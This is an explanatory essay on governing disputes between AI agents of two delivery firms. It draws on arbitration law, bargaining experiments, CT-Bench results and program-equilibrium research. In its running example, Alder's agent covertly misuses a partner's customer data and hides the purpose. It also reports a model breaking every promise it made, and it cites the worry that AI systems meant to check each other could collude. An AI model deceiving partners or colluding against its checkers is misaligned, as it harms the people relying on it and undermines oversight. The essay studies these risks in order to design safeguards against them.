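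| Standard | Question about the customer data | Likely ruling | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reading | Did Alder's agent break a clause? | No breach, because the parcels arrived on time and no clause mentions the discounts | Unforeseen defections go unpunished |
| Guiding principles | Did the agent deal honestly and give Birch's interests comparable weight? | Breach | A firm can exploit vague principles |
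| Fairness | Was the conduct fair in the circumstances? | Probably a breach | The ruling, and especially the fine, is harder to predict |

*Overcoming contractual incompleteness* (Frydlinger and Hart, 2023) recommends writing six principles into the contract: loyalty, equity, honesty, integrity, autonomy and reciprocity. It defines loyalty as treating the other party's interests as comparable in importance to one's own, and equity as seeking proportionate shares of resources, rights and risks. If Alder's agent gains 4 by exploiting the data and Birch loses 12, an agent that gave Birch's losses more than a third of the weight of its own gains would have refrained. Loyalty requires nearly equal weight, so Alder's agent has clearly violated it. The agent also violated honesty by using data that Birch had supplied for routing and hiding the real purpose.

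Frydlinger and Hart expect the principles to work mainly by changing what the parties themselves consider reasonable. Suppose a bridge closes and Birch's vans face months of detours. Alder could lend Birch some vans, which would cost Alder 4 and save Birch 6, but the contract doesn't require it. In standard theory, Birch would pay Alder 5 for the loan. Frydlinger and Hart argue that people resent paying for something they feel they are already owed, so the deal may never happen. Birch might instead engage in what they call shading, which means retaliating in ways the contract cannot prevent, such as answering Alder's queries slowly.

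If both firms consider only their own payoffs, Alder lends nothing and Birch feels entitled to the whole loan. Suppose shading costs Alder half of what Birch feels it was denied, or 3. The firms also miss the net gain of 2 from the loan, so together they lose 5. Now suppose the principles lead each firm to put 40% of the weight on the other's payoff. With a moderate dislike of lopsided outcomes (ρ = 0.5 in Frydlinger and Hart's formula), Alder lends 40% of the vans, but Birch thinks it should have lent 77%. The combined loss falls to about 2.3.

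Their main case is a contract between a health authority on Vancouver Island and a group of hospital doctors. The 2008 contract did not specify when an increase in patients would entitle the doctors to more paid hours. Workloads rose, the authority did not add hours, and some doctors refused to admit emergency patients. In 2015 the administration temporarily suspended some doctors' privileges. The two sides signed a new contract with guiding principles in 2018. When Covid-19 later cut the number of patients by 60%, they agreed to reduce the doctors' hours and pay while keeping everyone employed.

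Frydlinger and Hart have only a handful of such cases, mostly based on interviews with participants, and Frydlinger helped develop the method and advises companies on it. The method also includes workshops and regular meetings, which may explain some of its success. Frydlinger and Hart think the principles work because they rest on social norms that people already hold, and software may not respond in the same way. But the principles would still give an arbiter something to apply. Frydlinger and Hart warn that a party could threaten to bring a case over an ambiguous principle to extract a concession, which is another reason to charge for failed complaints.

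A power to decide by fairness is useful when the principles conflict or none of them fits. However, under the Model Law even an arbiter with this power must follow the contract, so Alder could argue that the delivery window allows late-afternoon deliveries. The firms can prevent this by adding that staying within a numerical limit does not excuse conduct meant to harm the partner. The arbiter would then apply the specific terms first, the principles second and general fairness last. To make the arbiter's rulings easier to predict, the firms could attach ten sample cases with answers they both accept.

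### On what evidence

Unless the parties agree otherwise, an arbiter under the Model Law decides what evidence to admit and how much weight to give it. It can also appoint an expert and require the parties to give the expert access to documents and property. Each party must have a full opportunity to present its case, and must receive whatever the other submits to the arbiter.

That last rule is awkward when the evidence is Birch's customer list or Alder's planning logs. The firms could have a neutral expert read the logs and give both sides only a report. The mandate should also cover missing logs. The Model Law lets the arbiter decide on the evidence it has, which could reward Alder for deleting its logs. The firms could instead let the arbiter assume that missing logs would have supported the other side.

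An agent with a much stronger model might win a dispute by producing better arguments for a weaker case. The proposal for AI companies would bar each side from using AI to its advantage in a dispute unless the other side has free and equal access to the same technology.

The firms also have to decide how much proof the arbiter needs. When the arbiter fined 80% of defectors and 10% of innocent agents, a fine of 6 was enough to deter a defection that gains 4. Suppose demanding near-certainty would lower these rates to 50% and 1%. With the same fine, defecting would then raise the expected penalty by only 2.9, so the firms would need a fine of about 8.2 to deter it. They can protect innocent agents with a high standard of proof, but only if they can afford larger fines.

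### With what remedies

If the arbiter could only impose fines, Birch's customers might stay at the end of the afternoon round. It should also be able to order an agent to stop a practice, undo its effects and compensate the partner.

The power to make rules for future cases is particularly useful. After the first case, the arbiter could rule that the planner may order stops only by distance, load and delivery window. A program can check whether the planner follows this rule, so the arbiter would not have to judge the same trick twice. The firms could let either side reject a new rule within a week, to prevent the arbiter from gradually rewriting their contract.

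The mandate should cap fines. At the original rates of 80% and 10%, a cap of 10 on each fine lets the firms deter defections that gain up to 7. A yearly cap on a firm's total fines would protect it from a series of mistaken rulings, but once the firm reached that cap, the threat of fines would no longer deter its agent for the rest of the year.

### Free rulings and final offers

The arbiter can set an amount freely or choose between the parties' proposals. Under final-offer arbitration, each side submits a figure and the arbiter must pick one of the two. Major League Baseball uses this procedure for salaries, and the United States uses it for some medical bills.

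Supporters of final-offer arbitration want to stop arbitrators from splitting the difference, because that practice encourages exaggerated claims. *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration* (1986) found that arbitrators who were free to choose an amount tended to split the difference and showed virtually no sign of systematically considering the facts. Other economists found that arbitrators consider both the offers and the facts, and rely more on the facts when the offers are far apart.

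Suppose the firms disagree about how much Birch has lost, and both expect the arbiter's own estimate to fall anywhere between 50 and 300 with equal probability. Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024), in *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, used these figures for some of their cases. If the arbiter can rule freely, Birch expects 175. Under final-offer rules, the arbiter picks the proposal closer to its estimate. If Alder proposes 50, Birch's options include these:

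| Birch's proposal | Chance that the arbiter picks it | Birch's expected award |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70% | 155 |
| 250 | 60% | 170 |
| 300 | 50% | 175 |
| 350 | 40% | 170 |

Birch does best by proposing 300, and by the same reasoning Alder does best by proposing 50, so the offers stay at opposite ends of the range. If both firms knew that the estimate would fall between 150 and 200, they would propose 150 and 200. The offers therefore move closer together because the arbiter is more predictable, not because of the final-offer rule.

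The rule makes arbitration riskier, since Birch receives either 50 or 300. Its supporters hoped this risk would encourage settlements. If arbitration costs each firm 75, both would on average do better with any settlement between 100 and 250 than with arbitration.

Dorobiala and colleagues tested this with 204 students in 1,530 negotiations in which only one player knew how strong the case was. Under free rulings, the students failed to settle in 41% of negotiations. Under final-offer rules, they failed in 56% when they submitted their offers after the talks and in 37% when they exchanged offers before. The difference between 37% and 41% could be due to chance. In several earlier experiments where both sides had the same information, disputes were 5 to 12 percentage points less common under free rulings than when final offers followed the talks.

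Kritikos found the opposite in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*. A third of negotiations ended in dispute when the arbiter could rule freely, compared with about 10% without arbitration and only slightly more than 10% under final-offer rules. Final-offer rules also doubled the share of equal splits to 80%.

Overconfidence may explain why the rule often disappoints. In one bargaining experiment, people on average thought their own final offer had a 68% chance of winning, although the two sides' chances can only add up to 100%. In *The Chilling Effect of Optimism*, Dickinson showed in theory and in the laboratory that optimistic parties make offers further apart. More elaborate rules may not help. *A comparison of conventional, final offer, and combined arbitration for dispute resolution* tested combined arbitration, which should in theory make offers converge,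 and found that it produced more disputes than either of the other two procedures.

A nonbinding recommendation before the ruling seems to work better. Dickinson (2014), in *Alternative dispute resolution*, reviews experiments in which such a recommendation brought the parties' positions closer together and reduced disputes, even when it did not affect the final ruling. Recommendations worked best when the final ruling mostly adopted them or mostly ignored them. Alder and Birch could therefore have the arbiter send them a draft ruling, give them two days to settle, and confirm the draft unless someone finds a serious error.

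Final offers could still help settle disputes over a single number, such as the value of lost customers, if the firms exchange them before negotiating. They are less suitable for deciding what Alder's agent must change, because both proposals may be bad.

### How fast, and what holds until the arbiter rules

The Model Law sets no deadline for a ruling, and only provides for replacing an arbiter who fails to act without undue delay. Alder and Birch might allow one hour for an emergency order and five working days for a ruling, with one extension. If the arbiter misses the deadline, a substitute named in the contract would take over. The extension is useful because the loser might challenge a late ruling, and courts can set aside a ruling if the arbiter did not follow the agreed procedure.

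In the meantime, the arbiter can order the parties to keep or restore the status quo, prevent harm, or preserve money and evidence. To obtain an order to restore the old schedule, Birch would have to show three things under the Model Law:

1. Money could not adequately repair the harm that Birch is likely to suffer without the order.
2. This harm substantially outweighs the harm that the order would cause Alder.
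3. Birch has a reasonable chance of winning the case.

Birch could argue that customers who leave over late parcels may never return, however much Alder pays. If the arbiter later finds that it should not have granted the order, Birch has to cover the damage. The arbiter can ask Birch for a deposit to make sure that happens.

By the time Birch complains, late deliveries may have been the status quo for weeks, so the mandate should define the status quo as the last schedule that neither firm disputed. It should also require both firms to keep sharing data, so that Birch doesn't retaliate while the case is pending, and to preserve their logs as soon as either complains. If a warning might lead Alder to delete evidence, the Model Law allows the arbiter to issue a preliminary order before notifying Alder. The arbiter must notify Alder immediately afterwards, and the order expires after 20 days.

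### Finality and appeal

Under the Model Law, the loser has three months to ask a court to set an award aside, and can do so only on a few grounds. The New York Convention, formally the *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards*, gives courts a similar list in Article V for refusing to enforce awards from abroad. The main grounds are:

- The agreement was invalid, or a party lacked the legal capacity to make it.
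- A party did not receive proper notice or could not present its case.
- The arbiter decided something outside the mandate.
- The choice of arbiter or the procedure departed from what the parties had agreed.
- The law does not allow arbitration of the subject, or the award conflicts with public policy.

A guide for judges from the International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA) describes the Convention's list as exhaustive and notes that the party resisting the award has the burden of proof. *Issues relating to challenging and enforcing arbitration awards* (Norton Rose Fulbright, 2019) adds that the defects must be serious. Courts do not rehear the merits, so a factual mistake is not enough.

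If an arbiter exceeds the mandate, the rest of the award can remain valid. Suppose the arbiter fines Alder 6 for misusing the data and also orders it to sell Birch a depot, which the mandate does not allow. A court could set aside the order to sell the depot and leave the fine in place.

Neither list mentions partiality by name. Under the Model Law's default procedure, a party must challenge an arbiter within 15 days of learning of circumstances that raise justifiable doubts about the arbiter's impartiality. If the challenge fails, the party has 30 days to take it to court. After the award, a party can also raise bias under the grounds concerning procedure or public policy. A party that knows the arbiter has broken the agreed procedure and continues without promptly objecting loses the right to object, so Alder cannot hold back a complaint to use if Alder loses the case.

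The firms could agree on their own appeal to a second arbiter, but this might weaken deterrence. Suppose every fined agent appeals to an equally accurate arbiter whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. The two arbiters would agree to fine 64% of defectors and 1% of innocent agents. A fine of 6 would then raise a defector's expected penalty by 3.8, which is less than its gain of 4, so the firms would have to raise the fine to about 6.4. They could also limit appeals to unusually large fines, where protecting an innocent firm matters more.

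### Limits that an agent can check

An agent should take the same approach as the courts. If Alder's agent obeys only the rulings it agrees with, Birch gains little from having an arbiter, because Alder's agent still judges its own conduct. Birch needs a promise that the agent will also obey rulings it thinks are wrong.

The firms can make this promise safer by limiting what the arbiter may order. Before obeying, an agent could check that the right arbiter signed the ruling, that both sides had a chance to respond, that the fine is within the cap and that the mandate allows each order. None of these checks requires the agent to judge who should have won. If one order fails a check, the agent should still obey the others.

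When they sign, the firms accept even the worst ruling that could pass these checks. Each firm should ask what a careless or hostile arbiter could do within the limits, and tighten any limit that would allow ruinous harm. Some limits will still need interpretation, and an agent that wants to avoid a fine has a reason to interpret them in its own favor. If an agent doubts that an order is within the limits, it should obey until the arbiter or a court decides, unless the order is illegal or requires something irreversible, such as deleting data.

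### Code or natural language

The firms can write the caps, deadlines and permitted orders as code, but "loyalty" and "fairness" have to stay in natural language. Wyse and colleagues compared the two forms in CT-Bench, the game in which players cross a board by giving up colored chips. Six language models released in 2025 played on 80 boards, mostly against copies of themselves. On 20 boards both players could reach the goal without help, on 20 neither could, and on 40 only one could. The models were instructed to be selfish. They earned 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each leftover chip, but nothing if they failed.

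Besides making a contract, players could promise to pay for some of each other's moves, and could later break these promises. The results for the 20 boards where the players depended on each other were:

| Contract | Games in which both finished | Further deals proposed per game | Further deals accepted per game | Refusals to trade that cited the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | – | – | – |
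| Natural language, read by a judge model | 46% | 1.4 | 0.7 | 94% |
| Code | 79% | 3.0 | 1.4 | 74% |

Each player needed exactly two chips from the other on these boards, but both kinds of contract covered only about 1.3 squares per player, so the players had to make further deals. Wyse and colleagues blame the poor result with natural-language contracts on players who refused further deals because they thought the contract was enough. The judge made 3 errors in the 1,155 moves it approved, although Wyse and colleagues don't report how often it wrongly rejected a move. The pattern was similar when players exchanged chips directly. They earned 64% of the highest possible joint score with natural-language contracts and 93% without a contract.

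Part of the difference may come from what players were shown rather than from the code itself. Players with coded contracts had to confirm a short list of the covered squares, while the others had only their original conversation. The list may have made it easier to notice what was missing. If so, a natural-language mandate with a clear summary might work nearly as well as code.

Natural-language contracts did help against an unreliable partner, though less than coded ones. In the games without a contract, Qwen-3-30B broke all 31 of its promises, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0 points when it moved first against it. GPT-4.1's average rose to 23 with a natural-language contract and 54 with a coded one.

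An open-ended mandate could discourage side deals even more, because agents might expect the arbiter to decide anything they leave unsettled. Alder and Birch should tell their agents that the arbiter does not replace ordinary bargaining and have them list unsettled matters every week.

CT-Bench does not test whether a judge can apply a broad standard, because its judge only had to match moves to named squares. The players also had no future dealings to protect. Most models played each board only once with each type of contract. When GPT-4.1 played every board five times, the share of games with natural-language contracts in which both players finished changed by 10 percentage points.

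Alder and Birch can learn more by having their own agents run the same simulated month several times with the mandate and several times without it. If the runs with the mandate have far fewer side deals and more idle vans, the firms should rewrite their instructions before real deliveries begin.

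## Following an advisor that each agent only models

A route planner sometimes has to act within five seconds, too soon to wait for an arbiter whose mandate can give her five working days to rule. Agents that cannot wait for the arbiter, or cannot reach her, can each work out what she would say and act on that. Vladimir Nesov has described in a series of LessWrong comments how this might work even between agents that never exchange a message.

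### Nesov's adjudicator

Nesov suggests that two agents trying to coordinate without communicating should both model a small program R, which he calls an adjudicator. Each agent runs its own copy of R and lets the result direct part of its behavior. Nesov compares R to laws, social norms and moral principles, which govern only a narrow part of what people do but do so in the same way for many people. People usually imagine the agents modeling each other instead, so that Alder's agent predicts what Birch's agent will do, which depends on what Birch's agent predicts about Alder's, and so on.

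R can be far simpler than either agent. Alder's agent is a huge neural network that Birch's agent could never model in detail, and Alder's can't model Birch's in detail either, but both can know R completely. R doesn't need to know everything about the two agents, just as the agents don't need to know everything about the roads.

Each agent decides whether to accept R before it knows what R will advise. If Alder's agent looked at the advice first, it would follow R only when it liked the answer, and Birch could not rely on that agent. Nesov expects early acceptance to prevent commitment races too. An agent that doesn't know whom R will favor has no reason to rush to commit, although it might still rush to choose a different R.

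R can also take into account every place where an agent follows it. An adviser who worked only for Alder would treat Birch's behavior as fixed and might recommend cheating. R's answer will guide both agents, so it compares a year in which both take their openings, worth 6 to each, with a year in which neither does, worth 10 to each, and advises both to refrain. To reason this way, R needs something like functional decision theory, in which a decision-maker chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its reasoning at once.

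Nesov points out that 23 + 17 is 40 no matter who does the sum. Likewise, a powerful agent cannot change R's answer to a given question just by being the one that runs R. It can only feed R different facts, run a different program, or ignore the result.

His most concrete example is a well-known algorithm called harsanyi(X, Y), presumably after the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued for maximizing average welfare. If processes X and Y would both predictably abide by the algorithm, each can check this about the other, run the algorithm and do its part without further thought. Suppose a bridge closes while the link between the two planners is down, and both planners know the same three emergency plans:

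| Plan | Gain to Alder | Gain to Birch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm serves its own customers | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Alder serves the north bank, Birch the south | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Birch serves the north bank, Alder the south | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Alder prefers the second plan and Birch prefers the third. If each firm followed its preference, both would send their vans north and nobody would serve the south. If harsanyi(X, Y) picks the plan with the highest total, both planners arrive at the second plan and each firm covers its own bank.

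### Will the other agent follow it?

Another forum user asked Nesov how anyone could tell that a "giant messy agent" would follow R rather than let a partner waste resources on it. Agents that never meet can't inspect a proposed contract or test a delegate before they risk much, as agents that deal with each other directly can. The user thought an agent might get around this by observing what others committed to while they were still small enough to understand, but that small agents might make bad commitments.

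Nesov replied that an agent only has to follow R. R has to work out who else follows it, and should do so without using facts about any one agent's situation, like a reasoner behind a veil of ignorance. R doesn't need to understand any particular partner and might only need to determine whether enough agents of a certain kind follow it, as with a fundraising pledge that takes effect once enough people have signed.

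The reply explains who should ask the question without answering it. R needs evidence about the giant messy agent as much as Birch does, and a small program that ignores Birch's own observations may have less. Nesov's reply is more convincing for large populations, where R can rely on averages, than for two firms. In the harsanyi example, he himself has each process verify that the other will comply.

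The firms don't need certainty, though. In the earlier model, an honest agent expects 10 from the venture if its partner is honest and 4 if its partner takes every opening, compared with 7 from going alone. So Alder should join if it thinks Birch's agent is at least 50% likely to follow R. But once both have joined, Alder's agent would still gain 2 on average by ignoring R. Evidence that Birch is trustworthy doesn't reduce that temptation unless Birch's behavior depends on whether Alder follows R too.

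### What agents can prove by reading each other's code

Game theorists have studied this kind of dependence in games where each player submits a program that can read the other's code. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one. In a simple example that Moshe Tennenholtz gave in 2004, both players in a prisoner's dilemma submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Neither player can gain by switching to a program that defects, because the two programs would no longer match and the other player's program would defect too.

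He also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself against opponents trying to minimize its payoff. But the method is fragile, because if Birch's programmer renames one variable, the two programs no longer match and both defect.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed a more tolerant program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem to face an infinite regress, because each must prove that the other will find a proof about the first. They escape it through Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. The argument takes four steps:

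1. By design, Alder's FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that Birch's will, and the same holds the other way round.
2. A proof that both will cooperate would contain a proof about each of them.
3. So if "both cooperate" is provable, both will cooperate, and the statement is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, "both cooperate" is therefore provable. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

A partner cannot exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's proof system never proves anything false. Two FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different languages. FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everybody. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, so they designed PrudentBot, which defects against such programs.

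FairBot may search for a proof forever, but real agents have limited time. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied a version that defects if it finds no proof within a set length. Two of these programs still cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science students and faculty to predict the outcome, around 95% expected both programs to run out of time and defect.

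The mirror-image program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, even though the rule sounds friendlier, because a proof that both defect would make both defect, and by Löb's theorem this means such a proof exists. Firms whose agents currently cooperate when in doubt should therefore change that policy before they open their code to each other.

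In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since put this theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also settled what happens when the cautious program meets the trusting one, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. In a variant where programs get only partial information about each other, they found that more transparency led to more cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They see this partly as a danger, since AI systems meant to check each other might collude.

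Programs can also avoid the regress by simulating each other, provided the simulations eventually stop. If each program always ran the other first, neither would finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes an earlier solution by Oesterheld, in which a program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If that probability is 5%, a chain of simulations ends after 19 steps on average. The innermost copy cooperates, so the program that simulated it cooperates too, and so on up to the real programs. However, a program that always defects can exploit this one 5% of the time.

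With three players, each simulation starts almost two more on average, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they stop.

A shared arbiter, R, makes the task easier because R never has to predict how either agent reasons about the other. Each agent needs to prove only that its partner follows R, and it can do so before anyone knows how R will rule. That one proof covers every later ruling, including rulings on tricks nobody has thought of yet.

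Proving anything about a large neural network is much harder. Cooper and colleagues say it may be impossible, and Critch and colleagues note that their programs reward only cooperation they can verify, so an honest agent with tangled code would go unrewarded. Alder and Birch could instead have a short program run R and control the vans. Each firm would then need to inspect only that program, but the agents could still misbehave in any part of the business the program doesn't control.

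Language models can read such programs fairly well, but they make mistakes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and revealing names. Programs that made random choices were harder to judge. An agent that relies on such a reading should treat the result as evidence of honesty and keep its initial stakes low.

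### How modeled rulings diverge

Suppose both agents sincerely follow the regulator they named as their arbiter, but each has to imagine her rulings. If their models of her agree on each decision with probability 0.99, and the decisions are independent, they agree on all 50 decisions with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or only 61%. If they agree on each decision with probability 0.999, the chance that they agree on all 50 is 95%.

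Real disagreements probably cluster. Two models of the regulator might match on everything except staffing, but differ on that every week. This makes a year without disagreement more likely than the calculation implies, but a year with one disagreement is likely to contain several. Even a single disagreement can be damaging if it starts a cycle of retaliation.

Establishing such high rates of agreement takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that their agents agree at least 99% of the time, the firms would need about 300 staged cases with no disagreements. For 99.9%, they would need about 3,000.

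The agents may disagree because they know different facts. Even with a perfect model of the regulator, they would get different answers if Alder's agent asked about a deliberate scheme and Birch's asked about a slow afternoon.

The agents may also model the regulator differently. One might have read her published decisions while the other knows only her job title. Using the same language model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on real two-party cases and asked models which side should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes gave a different winner when asked the same question again, even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most probable next word.

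A model can answer the same request differently because of how the computer runs it. A provider usually processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This can change the rounding slightly, which can change a word and everything after it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* analyzes the problem. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), the lab sent one model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different texts. Many of these could still have reached the same conclusion, but an agent that follows verdicts cannot rely on that.

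The wording of the question also matters. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports that language models' answers about the ordinary meaning of legal terms shift with the phrasing of the prompt. If Alder's agent asks whether the schedule "breaches" the agreement and Birch's asks whether the two are "compatible", they may get different rulings from the same model.

Finally, an agent may model the regulator in its own favor. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments in which people did something very close to following a modeled advisor. Participants were randomly assigned to be plaintiff or defendant, read the same case file, and predicted what a judge who had read that file would award. Their predictions favored their own side. Babcock and Loewenstein trace the bias to selective evaluation of the evidence and show that it causes negotiations to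 fail. The bias appeared even though participants had the same facts and were predicting a real decision, so shared information and a well-defined judge are not enough to prevent it.

The bias also makes a modeled advisor look more attractive than it is. The economist George Loewenstein explains in Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* that people with a strong bias may not realize a third party could disagree with them. This can help get both sides to accept an outside arbiter, whose real ruling then corrects at least one of them. A modeled advisor never corrects either side, so Alder and Birch may both be happy with the regulator until they act on their separate versions of her.

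### Keeping the rulings together

Agents that can exchange only a little information can compare their predicted verdicts before acting. If the regulator can only allow or forbid an act, each verdict takes one bit. When the verdicts differ, both agents use a safe default, such as the last schedule neither firm disputed. To prevent one agent from waiting and copying the other, each should first send its verdict encrypted and reveal the key only after receiving the other's encrypted verdict.

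For a batch of 50 cases, the agents can save bits by comparing 20-bit fingerprints of all their verdicts. If any verdicts differ, the fingerprints will still match only about once in a million times. If the fingerprints differ, the agents can find one disagreement by repeatedly comparing fingerprints for half of the remaining cases, which takes about six more rounds.

Comparing verdicts works only for cases that both agents know about. Alder's agent would have to mention its scheme before Birch's agent could judge it. The mandate could require an agent to announce any new use of the partner's data, but a dishonest agent would keep quiet.

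Before the link fails, the firms can also agree on one fixed model, one prompt and one form for stating the facts. They should fix the software that runs the model too. In tianpan.co's account, all 1,000 answers became identical once the lab's software did its sums in the same order regardless of how many requests it was processing. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% from this approach, compared with 61.5% for the lab's original version. That delay matters little for a few rulings a day.

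The two agents will then get the same rulings from the same inputs, but those rulings can be wrong. If the model doesn't account for the harm to Birch's customers, both agents will allow the late deliveries. They avoid a feud, which is often the more urgent aim, but Birch still loses money.

A fixed model also limits self-serving rulings, because Alder's agent can no longer adjust the regulator to suit itself. The agent can still choose which facts to put on the form, so the firms might have a separate program fill it in from the logs, call the parties "Firm 1" and "Firm 2", and list the weaknesses in each firm's case. Loewenstein reports that people became a little less biased when they listed the weaknesses in their own case, but not when they wrote an essay from the other side's point of view.

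If the agents cannot use the same model, they can limit themselves to acting on clear cases. Suppose each agent estimates how wrong the regulator would consider an act, from 0 to 100, and neither estimate is off by more than 10 points, so the two differ by at most 20. The firms could tell their agents to go ahead with a doubtful act only if they score it below 40, and to retaliate only against acts they score above 60. Any act that Alder's agent allows itself will then score below 60 with Birch's agent, so Birch's agent will not retaliate. The drawback is that the agents will skip some harmless acts and fail to retaliate against some bad ones.

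This guarantee depends on both agents having the same facts. A secret motive can easily move a score by more than 20 points.

### What a hearing would have brought out

Suppose Alder's agent thinks late deliveries would cost Birch only 3, since it cannot see Birch's accounts. The scheme gains Alder 4, so the agent's model of the regulator might predict that she would accept it. Birch knows the loss is 12, and its model would predict that she would forbid the scheme. At a hearing, Birch would produce its accounts and the regulator would see both figures. When each agent only models her, neither model includes all the relevant information.

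Birch could fix this by sending its accounts in advance, but it has a good reason to keep them private, because they also show which customers are worth stealing.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this dilemma with two countries on the verge of war. The first proposes how to divide a territory but doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. If the first thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, and the second, if it is strong, rejects the offer and fights. The second could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point.

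Suppose the first country would gain 2 from a surprise attack on the right place and lose 3 from an attack on the wrong place. While it has to guess, it would lose 0.5 on average by attacking, so it doesn't attack. An inspection would reveal where to strike, so the second country keeps the inspectors out, and the war they could have prevented goes ahead.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each side submits a device, such as a program, that reveals that side's private information only if the other side's device is committed to revealing its own and to using the information it receives as agreed. Otherwise, the device reveals nothing and switches to a punishment. In the example, the second country would admit inspectors only if the first had bound itself to make a fair offer and not to launch a surprise attack.

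DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices that disclose information conditionally can sustain any achievable outcome that each party expects to be at least as good as being punished. This includes outcomes that nobody could improve on without hurting someone else. Earlier devices that disclosed unconditionally could support fewer outcomes, because they also gave information to cheaters, who could use it against the other parties. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend Oesterheld's simulation method so that actual programs can disclose conditionally without waiting for each other forever.

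Birch could use the same idea with a model of the regulator that runs in secure hardware, and give the model its accounts only if Alder submits its planning logs on the same terms. Both agents would then act on one ruling based on both sets of facts.

The result depends on strong assumptions. A party may withhold information but cannot fake it, so the logs and accounts would need signatures from systems that neither firm can alter. The parties must also be able to read each other's devices and bind themselves to them, which DiGiovanni and Clifton say the systems of their time could not do. Conditional disclosure restores only information that somebody knows to be relevant. At a hearing, the regulator might ask why the same forty customers kept appearing at the end of the round. An agent that only models the regulator can raise that question only if it thinks of it and can see the deliveries.

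### What one number about similarity can do

Reading a partner's code or accounts requires a lot of access. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, asked whether agents could cooperate if each saw only a single number measuring how different their policies were.

In one example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma each receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player submits a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the reported difference between the two thresholds is at or below its own threshold. The reported difference is the actual difference plus random noise between 0 and 1.

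If both submit a threshold of 1, the difference never exceeds it and both always cooperate. Suppose Alder lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that it can defect more often. The two policies now differ by 0.1, which raises the number each agent compares with its threshold, so Alder cooperates 80% of the time and Birch 90%. Alder gains 0.2 from its own defections but loses 0.3 because Birch cooperates less, and its average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9.

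With a suitable measure of difference, agents that see only a single number for how much they differ can reach the same range of outcomes as agents with full access to each other's code. Under further conditions, which the prisoner's dilemma meets, the best equilibrium is unique and treats both players equally, so they don't have to negotiate over which one to use. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and learning programs that started from random settings usually ended up there. Some reached partial cooperation when Oesterheld and colleagues first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves.

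Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine language models similarity scores from 0% to 100% before a prisoner's dilemma. Six of them always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, and never at higher scores. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

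The theory of Oesterheld and colleagues doesn't explain this behavior, because the models received a score that stayed the same if they defected. Many of them instead reasoned that a similar partner would probably make the same choice. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3. If the partner copies a defection with probability b and otherwise cooperates, a defector gets 3 − 2b on average, which is less than 2 when b is above one half. Evidential decision theorists accept this kind of argument, but causal decision theorists reject it because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

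Either way, the argument needs a score that helps predict how the partner will choose. Kundu and colleagues told the models that their scores came from various tests, including moral dilemmas, exam questions, and sequences of random die rolls or coin tosses. The source made little difference. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognized that the random sequences were irrelevant, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score reached 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more as the score from random sequences rose.

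Kundu and colleagues then calculated real scores in two ways, by comparing the models' answers on a test and by having the models judge each other's answers and explanations. The models played with these scores. The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that they achieved:

| Test behind the score | Score from comparing answers | Score from the models' own judgment |
|---|---|---|
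| Moral dilemmas | 73% | 73% |
| Personality questions | 71% | 63% |
| Problems in decision theory | 43% | 55% |
| Expert exam questions | 2% | 62% |

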